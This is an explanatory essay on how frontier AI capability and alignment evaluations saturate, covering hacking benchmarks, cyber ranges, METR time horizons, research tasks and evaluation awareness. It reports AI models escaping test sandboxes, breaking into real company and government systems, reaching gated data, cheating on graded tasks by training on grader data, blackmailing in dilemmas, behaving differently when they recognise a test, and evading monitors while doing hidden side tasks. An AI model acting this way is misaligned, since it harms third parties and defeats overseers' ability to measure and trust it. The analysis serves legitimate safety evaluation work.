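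A success on ExploitGym counts only if the model used the intended flaw, which an AI system checks. In Anthropic's results, the checker is always the same model that took the test. The designers validated the checking method against cases reviewed by experts, but Anthropic's comparisons would be more convincing if one model checked every result. Requiring the intended flaw makes sense for comparing skill at a particular task but not for estimating danger, because a different flaw would serve an attacker just as well. The number of times the model got in by any route would be more useful for ruling out dangerous hacking ability.

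These harder tests have already resolved one disagreement about how two models compare. In June 2026, Epoch AI explained that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had appeared similar because the first comparisons relied mostly on nearly saturated benchmarks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

The most direct approach is to have a model search current software for unknown flaws. Mythos Preview discovered previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found several new flaws during a week of testing with Opus 4.6. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported, and because the software is already in use, the results require little extrapolation to real conditions. But these discoveries are difficult to turn into a score. Once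 developers fix the flaws one model found, the next model has a harder target, so finding fewer flaws could mean either that the model is weaker or that the software is safer.

### Simulated networks

To test whether models can carry out a whole operation, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model finished it in six of 10 attempts in May, and an early version of Claude Opus 5 did so in eight of 10 in July. Ten attempts are too few to measure the differences precisely, but AISI can clearly no longer use The Last Ones to show that leading models can't attack a small, weakly protected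 network.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the result showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in three of 10 attempts. As of July, no other model had completed this range.

AISI then built a third range, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every computer. No model had finished it, according to AISI findings that Anthropic reproduced in the July card for Opus 5. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, although it completed fewer steps on average than either. Because Opus 5 came within one step of the end, the unsolved range gives a developer very little margin.

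The ranges still leave out much of a real attack. They are small, the model starts inside the network with a clear goal, and nobody responds when it sets off an alarm. AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access. It did not draw a strong conclusion about industrial systems. It had warned in April that undefended ranges would stop distinguishing the best models from one another, and it plans to add active defenders.

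CyScenarioBench, from the AI security company Irregular, already includes some of these missing features. Its simulated networks have monitoring that responds to attacks, and employees who vary in how careful they are about security. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents but wrote them from scratch and keeps them private, so models are less likely to have seen them. On the nine scenarios that Anthropic used, Opus 4.8 succeeded 24.4% of the time, Opus 5 33.7% and Mythos 5 47.0%, so the test still had plenty of room for higher scores in July.

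The September card does not report a CyScenarioBench score for Mythos 5.1. The card's four hacking tests all involve finding or exploiting flaws in individual pieces of software. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two hacking risk tiers but said it was getting closer to the higher one, which covers models that can carry out complete operations on their own and develop new methods of attack. This assessment may well be right, but the four tests provide little evidence about complete operations, and a result from a defended network would have made it easier to check.

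### When the model acts on the test

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking ExploitGym escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation.

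OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software, but it relied on software to contain them. If the models were good enough at the skill being measured, they could escape and interfere with the test itself. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how capable a model is cannot safely assume that it is too weak to do this.

The score depends on the same assumption. A model that copies a solution gets credit for an exploit it may not have been able to write. ExploitGym's check for the intended flaw probably wouldn't catch this, because the copied solution would use that flaw. Yet the model would have demonstrated hacking ability well beyond what the benchmark was designed to measure. The score is wrong if evaluators count the copied answers, but marking them as failures makes the model look weaker than it is.

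OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities models show in simulated networks also apply in the real world. This is fair because Hugging Face was a real company with its own security team. That team detected and stopped the intrusion, which is also evidence that defenders matter. A single incident that was not a planned experiment cannot establish how often a similar attack would succeed.

AISI discovered a related problem in its own testing a week later. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of two cyber ranges. In 10 of them, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made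 the task appear unsolvable to the model unless it exceeded its limits. If the model had stayed within those limits and failed, the failure would have been poor evidence of inability.

Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low", but in August it raised the rating to "low" because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. Those tests, designed to measure dangerous capabilities, had unexpectedly also produced evidence about how the models behave.

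AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do. It is restricting internet access in its ranges and adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Some of these controls will make the tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet freely. A model that fails in a closed network might succeed with outside tools or information, so evaluators will have to allow for this before treating the failure as reassuring.

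## Why did tests of autonomy and AI research run out?

In 2023, tests of autonomy focused on self-proliferation, a model's ability to escape and run copies of itself. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team tested GPT-4 on smaller jobs this would involve, such as installing a language model on a new server and hiring someone online to do a simple task. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself.

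It was reassuring when a model failed an autonomy test such as installing software on a rented server, because a model that cannot do that cannot run a copy of itself there. But most of these tasks are ordinary computer work, which developers were training models to do anyway. Evaluators soon turned to harder software work, and then to AI research, because a model that is good at research might speed up the development of its successors.

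### From software repairs to research tasks

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a checkpoint on the way to both automated research and self-replication. A model reaches it when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic tests for this with 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and the pass mark is half. Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 on average, just short of the mark and about the same as Claude Opus 4.5. Yet it passed most of Anthropic's harder tests of AI research. An evaluator who used only the software repairs would have concluded that the model had not reached the checkpoint, although Anthropic had already put in place the safeguards required at that level.

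*RE-Bench* (2024), by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, moved closer to research with seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, at which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. How the experts compared with AI agents depended heavily on how much time both were given. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agents.

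### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, METR began reporting models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours, or may run for much longer than two hours without completing anything difficult.

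METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 73% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 46 minutes.

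Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. The horizon gave developers a common scale for very different models, and it could keep rising as long as METR had tasks that the newest models failed.

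### When there are too few long tasks

Most of the tasks behind the original horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR enlarged the set for a second version, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in that version too. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that this made it hard to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

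Suppose a test set has only five tasks of about 20 hours, and the estimate depends on those alone. With β at 1, a model that completes two of them has a horizon of about 15 hours, and one that completes three has a horizon of about 26 hours, so one extra success raises the estimate by three-quarters. If the model completes all five, the results put no upper limit on its horizon. METR fits the curve to all its tasks together, which makes the estimate more stable, but the shorter tasks provide little information about where a strong model begins to fail.

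The human times are uncertain as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's account of Opus 4.6's horizon of roughly 12 hours, points out that METR has to guess the human time more often for long tasks than for short ones. Errors in these times make success appear to fall more gradually as tasks get longer. For a model that already succeeds at most of the tasks, this overestimates the horizon, which is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 12-hour horizon would then become about eight hours, with a range from five to 12.

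On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had added no later model by August. The horizon can still show that a model handles tasks of at least a certain length, but it is much less useful for ruling out a capability, because the work that developers most need to test takes longer than 16 hours. Anthropic's staff, for example, said that one of the two main things Opus 4.6 lacked was the ability to manage a week-long task (40 working hours) with ordinary ambiguity.

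METR could build tasks of that length, but they would not be useful for long. In 2025 it was fairly confident that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year. At that pace, the horizon of leading models would grow from 16 hours to 40 in four to 16 months. Timing humans on the tasks would also be slow, since each expert would need a full week for one attempt.

Even a precise time horizon would be an incomplete measure of what a model can do. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human completion times come from people new to the task. A researcher who knows a company's code may need much less time for the same job. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

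### Anthropic's research tasks

Anthropic built its own research tasks to test for AI R&D-4, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Experts estimated how many hours a person would need to reach particular scores. The system card for Mythos Preview gives these results:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Score worth 40 hours of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 252× | 190× (427× with other tools) | 399× | 300× |
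| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 |
| Compiler tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% |

The first row shows how much scores depend on elicitation. With Anthropic's standard tools, Opus 4.6 looked weaker than its predecessor and fell short of 200×, the score that corresponds to eight hours. With an experimental set of tools, the same model far exceeded the score that corresponds to 40 hours.

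These tasks either have no maximum score or have one that models have not yet reached, so they still distinguish between models. But Anthropic stopped using them to rule out dangerous capabilities because its models had passed the thresholds on most of them. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all the tasks, although by the company's own figures the model missed the 40-hour level on the compiler task. That miss gives little reassurance, because the model may be poor at writing compilers and still speed up research in many other ways.

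Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. In a task that rewarded faster training, it moved the computation into a part of the program that wasn't timed. In the forecasting task, it found and trained on the data that the grading program used. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores. Open-ended tasks resist saturation because scores can keep rising, but models can also raise those scores by finding better ways to cheat.

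One outside test suggests that longer, unpublished tasks can still reveal differences between models. An unnamed Anthropic partner gave models a machine-learning problem whose solution rests on five key insights. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four, work that might take an experienced engineer several days to a week. The partner warned that the problem was unusually easy to check, and that time limits had held Mythos Preview back.

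### Asking the staff

Most of Anthropic's evaluation tasks were saturated, so it based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other answers seemed to conflict with these, such as doubts that the model could manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that the five had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

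METR reviewed this evidence as an outside assessor, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

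The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so the corrections could only reduce their number. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, but it had only summaries of those conversations. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

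METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so developers can't use it when deciding whether to release a model.

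Of the 18 people Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview in April, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Those five out of 18 compare with five out of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. The share hardly changed, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much larger advance than usual. The samples are tiny and staff may have raised their standards, but a measure that doesn't respond to such a large improvement is weak support for ruling out that capability.

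Anthropic gave more weight to its daily experience with Mythos Preview. The official responsible for the policy judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic gave an example of the model's faults. After speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a faster time by chance, and recorded one such result as a new best. Good researchers rarely do this, so the example is informative, but nobody outside the company can tell how typical it is. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show others the basis for its judgement.

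### An index of many benchmarks

The threshold that replaced AI R&D-4 for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic looks for this in a capability index, adapted from one by Epoch AI, that combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, because one that does well on a hard benchmark would probably do well on easier ones.

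Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it. It then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the date as before it. In the April card the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose. Most of that range is above 2, so the index did not rule out a doubling.

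Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, for four reasons. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who reported little help from AI. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from weaker, earlier models, so the slope did not measure what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Early reports that the model had made major discoveries turned out to be exaggerated. Finally, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also depends on computing power.

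The interviews are the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check. The calculation is easier to examine. Anthropic estimated that progress would double only if staff became roughly ten times more productive again, on top of the existing fourfold gain. In the simplest formula, progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed power. If it takes a 40-fold gain in productivity to double progress, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. But if the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough to double progress. The conclusion depends on a number that is difficult to measure, and on staff estimates of the kind that METR distrusts.

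The index becomes less precise at the top, for much the same reason as the time horizon. Most of its benchmarks are too easy for the newest models. In September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends almost twice as far above the score as below it, which is expected when few tests are hard enough to show where a model fails.

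In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress, so the interval covers roughly seven months. If the pace of progress suddenly doubled, scores would rise by an extra 1.5 points a month. That extra rise would take nearly five months to cover the distance from the estimate for Mythos 5.1 to the top of its interval. The actual delay in detecting the change might be shorter, since errors that affect several models in the same way partly cancel when the models are compared, but a fast acceleration could still be well under way before the index clearly showed it.

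A single score can also miss a specialised gain. Mowshowitz describes an unreleased Anthropic system, Model 2, that was only 1.5 points ahead on the index. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without giving it a broad range of other skills. If so, the index is least sensitive to the kind of model that would matter most for automated research.

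Anthropic also assumes that AI cannot be speeding up progress unless overall progress has sped up. But AI could be offsetting a slowdown, a case that Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July.

### Lower confidence in August 2026

By the summer, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. Benzinga (2026), citing the company's August Risk Report, reports that AI had made research at Anthropic significantly faster, though Anthropic believed the speed had not yet doubled. The company was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating.

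The conclusion was the same as in April, but the evidence for it had changed. The task-based tests were saturated, so the remaining support came from surveys, the index and the company's own judgement, all of which are harder to check than whether a model failed a task.

### A test of research judgement

Anthropic's staff repeatedly told the company that its models lacked "taste", the judgement to choose good problems and experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability. Earlier tests of AI research measured it together with programming skill, so a model could score well by writing good code for mediocre ideas.

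TasteVal gives the two jobs to different models. The model being tested is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, is the Coder, which writes and runs the code. The Researcher has five days in total and 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. In an example task that the researchers published but did not use, the Researcher has to choose training text in nine languages from a large, messy collection, so that a small model trained on it predicts good web text as accurately as possible.

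The test has eight private tasks of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing used in the baseline attempt divided by the computing a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

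Among the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in any one model's score.

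A second measure, which compares final results and ignores computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The two measures can diverge because improvement usually slows late in a project. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 90% has a compute multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a final score about a tenth higher doubles the multiplier. Both measures are accurate, but a forecaster who saw only the compute multiplier would expect much faster change.

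The transcripts also show a difference in method that the scores leave out. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions had none either, which may mean that people can do well on these tasks without a new idea.

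### How long can TasteVal stay informative?

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to resist saturation. Scores are continuous, and the best possible score is far better than what the experts achieved, usually at a theoretical limit of the data. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk that models memorise them. The final scores should therefore have room to rise for some time.

The compute multiplier has less room to measure further gains. Once a model passes the expert's best score, the direct comparison depends only on how quickly the model reached that score, not on how far it goes beyond it. Opus 5.5's multiplier is equivalent to matching 40 hours of expert work in about 17 hours. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, a model a year later would need only about an hour, barely enough for a few experiments. To avoid this, Jaffe and Sherburn compare each system with a reference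 of a similar age, either the experts or an earlier model, and link the comparisons together. They can keep doing this, but each new link adds error and makes the comparison with people less direct.

TasteVal has already lost much of its value for ruling out expert-level performance, because a model was already above that level when the test appeared in October 2026. A developer could argue that these tasks are still far from real research, and there is evidence for this. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. With only four tasks, these drops were not statistically significant, and the human baseline came from the easier version. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and everything runs on one chip, while developers run many experiments at once on thousands.

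Some features of the test make the models look weaker than they are. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the model might do considerably better with a larger budget. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. The researchers treated the refusals as missing data, which is reasonable for one task but would be a serious problem if later models refused several.

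Marking also increasingly depends on the models. An auditor based on Opus 5.5, the top scorer, checked every run for cheating, and people reviewed only the cases it flagged. The auditor flagged no final submissions from the leading models, but any cheating that Opus 5.5 didn't recognise would have gone unnoticed. Anthropic described a similar worry in February, after using Opus 4.6 to fix faults in the software that was testing the same model.

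TasteVal is still informative about the speed of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, and its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in real AI research as on their tasks. Researchers could test that assumption by giving several generations of models the same unfinished problems from a working laboratory and having experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

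## When do alignment tests stop showing how a system will behave?

An alignment evaluation usually counts how often a model misbehaves, so a well-behaved model scores close to zero. If all the leading models score close to zero, developers may have solved the problem, or the test may have stopped detecting misbehavior. The scores look the same either way, so evaluators need to know why the models behaved well.

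A weak model may behave well because it can't do the harmful thing. A stronger model may do so because its developer trained it on similar cases, and a stronger one still because it recognises the test. The developer hopes for a different explanation, which is that the model behaves well in general. Evaluators can try to separate these explanations by changing the test:

| Why the model behaves well | A version without safety training attempts the harm | The model faces an unfamiliar kind of situation | Evaluators make the test harder to recognise |
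|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | It fails | It behaves well if the harm needs the same ability | No change |
| It trained on similar cases | It succeeds | It behaves worse | Little change |
| It recognises the test | It succeeds | It behaves well if it recognises this test too | It behaves worse |
| It behaves well in general | It succeeds | It behaves well | No change |

Real results are usually less clear than this, because more than one explanation can apply to the same model. The attempt at the harmful action is also uninformative if the model is sandbagging (failing on purpose).

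### Good behaviour from lack of ability

To work against its developer unnoticed, a model would have to understand its own situation and conceal what it was doing. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for these abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Eleven of their tests measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, and five measure stealth, its ability to reason about oversight and avoid it. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

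For those models, a developer could argue for safety without relying on honeypots. That argument is now much weaker. Anthropic runs its own tests of whether a model can complete a hidden side task during ordinary work while a monitor watches. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model succeeded on the LinuxArena test 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 14% with it, both the highest results so far. On the SHADE-Arena test, the success rate fell from 29% to 25%. These scores aren't comparable with Google DeepMind's, but a model that succeeds in about a fifth of its attempts can't be described as unable to do the task.

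The same system card describes a case where models appeared to behave well because they were unable to cheat. Anthropic trains its models on simulated computer tasks, and it found that around half of these tasks either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The tasks had seemed sound because earlier models hadn't found the openings, and the company hadn't checked them again with newer models. An evaluator who looked only at the earlier models' records would have concluded correctly that those models did not cheat on these tasks, but the records would have been a poor guide to what later models would do.

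### Good behaviour from training on similar cases

In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models from several developers into invented dilemmas and found that they sometimes took very harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behaviour away. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the dilemmas could not have appeared in that text.

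The researchers began by training on scenarios similar to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting the temptation. They measured the effect with three honeypot tests, which gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

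| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows both scored 1%, but someone who saw only that score could not have told which one to trust. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, in which an AI system puts the model through many other simulated situations. The model that had learned to give advice had the best overall result on misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on separate audits.

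Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like these, had the same problem after release. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models did.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it. For example, if 90% of well-aligned models and only 10% of badly aligned ones pass a honeypot test, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that a model is well aligned by nine. If training on similar cases raises those pass rates to 95% and 85%, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

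The results also suggest that training on data unlike the test can avoid this. In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI system only had to comment on it, so the data looked very different from the honeypots. If training on such data improves a honeypot score, that is better evidence that the model has learned something general. The evidence is still limited, because the audit that confirmed the improvement also consists of simulations, and Anthropic designed both the audit and the honeypots.

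Researchers can write new scenarios to check whether progress on an old test has carried over. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail test, case studies on its research blog described new scenarios in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or coached a person who was acting for them. These findings show that a near-zero blackmail rate is a poor guide to whether a model has these other faults. The earlier progress could still be real, because a model can improve greatly and still have other faults.

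### Good behaviour from recognising the test

Language models have recognised tests for several years. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified alignment tests from their transcripts and often worked out exactly what they were for. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests too. Its near-zero blackmail rate is therefore harder to interpret, because the score could be due to either this recognition or Anthropic's training on similar scenarios.

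By September 2026, Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, Forkast reports. The effect of evaluation awareness on a test score depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't:

test score = r × a + (1 − r) × b

A model's measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the share of tests it recognises, how often it misbehaves in those, and how often it misbehaves in the rest. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. If it recognises 40% of tests, its measured rate is 6%. If its successor behaves in the same way but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by two-thirds, although the model's behaviour with users had not changed.

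The formula also helps to judge one of OpenAI's results. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If Astra had recognised 41% of these tests, behaved perfectly in them, and otherwise behaved like Sol, it would still have gone beyond its target about 28% of the time. Recognition at that rate therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though Apollo's 41% comes from different tests and the true rate could be higher.

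A model may do well on an alignment test partly because it was trained on similar cases. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how its honeypot test related to that training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

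### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

Evaluators often measure whether a model recognizes a test by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared this method with measurements of internal activity in six models. The models' weights are public, so researchers can inspect that activity directly.

The researchers first wrote 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts gave them a direction from "test" to "real use". They could then use this direction as a linear probe, measuring where any other prompt fell along it.

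They tried the probe on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. A common measure of success is the chance that a probe will rate a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation. Guessing would give 50%. In every model, the probe scored above 70% at the best internal layer.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Each one answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and another AI system checked the answers for signs of evaluation awareness. For every model, it found none in at least 93.9% of the answers. The models also weren't reliably more likely to mention a test on questions that the probe ranked as more test-like. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen direction.

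Heidari and colleagues then altered four models' internal activity while the models were writing. Pushing it in the "test" direction raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. The direction therefore affects what a model writes, even though it doesn't predict which answers will mention a test.

This is good evidence that models can recognise a test without saying so. It is weaker evidence about how much they recognise, because test questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, and the probe may partly be detecting those differences. The researchers measured whether the models mentioned tests, but not whether they behaved better in them. To find out, someone would have to suppress the internal signal in a model that behaves well and see whether it starts to misbehave. If it did, and suppressing unrelated signals had no such effect,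 recognition would probably explain the good score.

The researchers also tracked the signal through training in two of the models. It was present before the developers trained the models to act as assistants, and became clearer afterward. Developers therefore probably can't prevent models from recognizing tests just by keeping tests out of the later stages of training.

Some evaluators have stopped trying to interpret the scores when models often recognize that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

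### Recognition can also make behaviour worse

In experiments Anthropic published in September 2026, models seemed to behave worse when they recognised a test. Anthropic gave models a simulated hacking contest whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs.

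In all of those harmful runs, the model had reasoned that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of them, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

The models were right about that, which makes the 82% difficult to interpret. In the formula above, a would be larger than b, so the test would make a model look more dangerous than it is in real use. The harmful runs still matter, because Mythos 5 had earlier attacked real systems while stating repeatedly that it was in a simulation. This happened during a hacking test that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet, and it is why Anthropic built the experiment.

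Anthropic has a plausible explanation for why a model would mistake real use for a test. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. It could then behave badly in real use because it believes it is being tested. Evaluators therefore need to know how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real, and how often that belief is correct.

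### What Claude did on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its test records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It published some of the results on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

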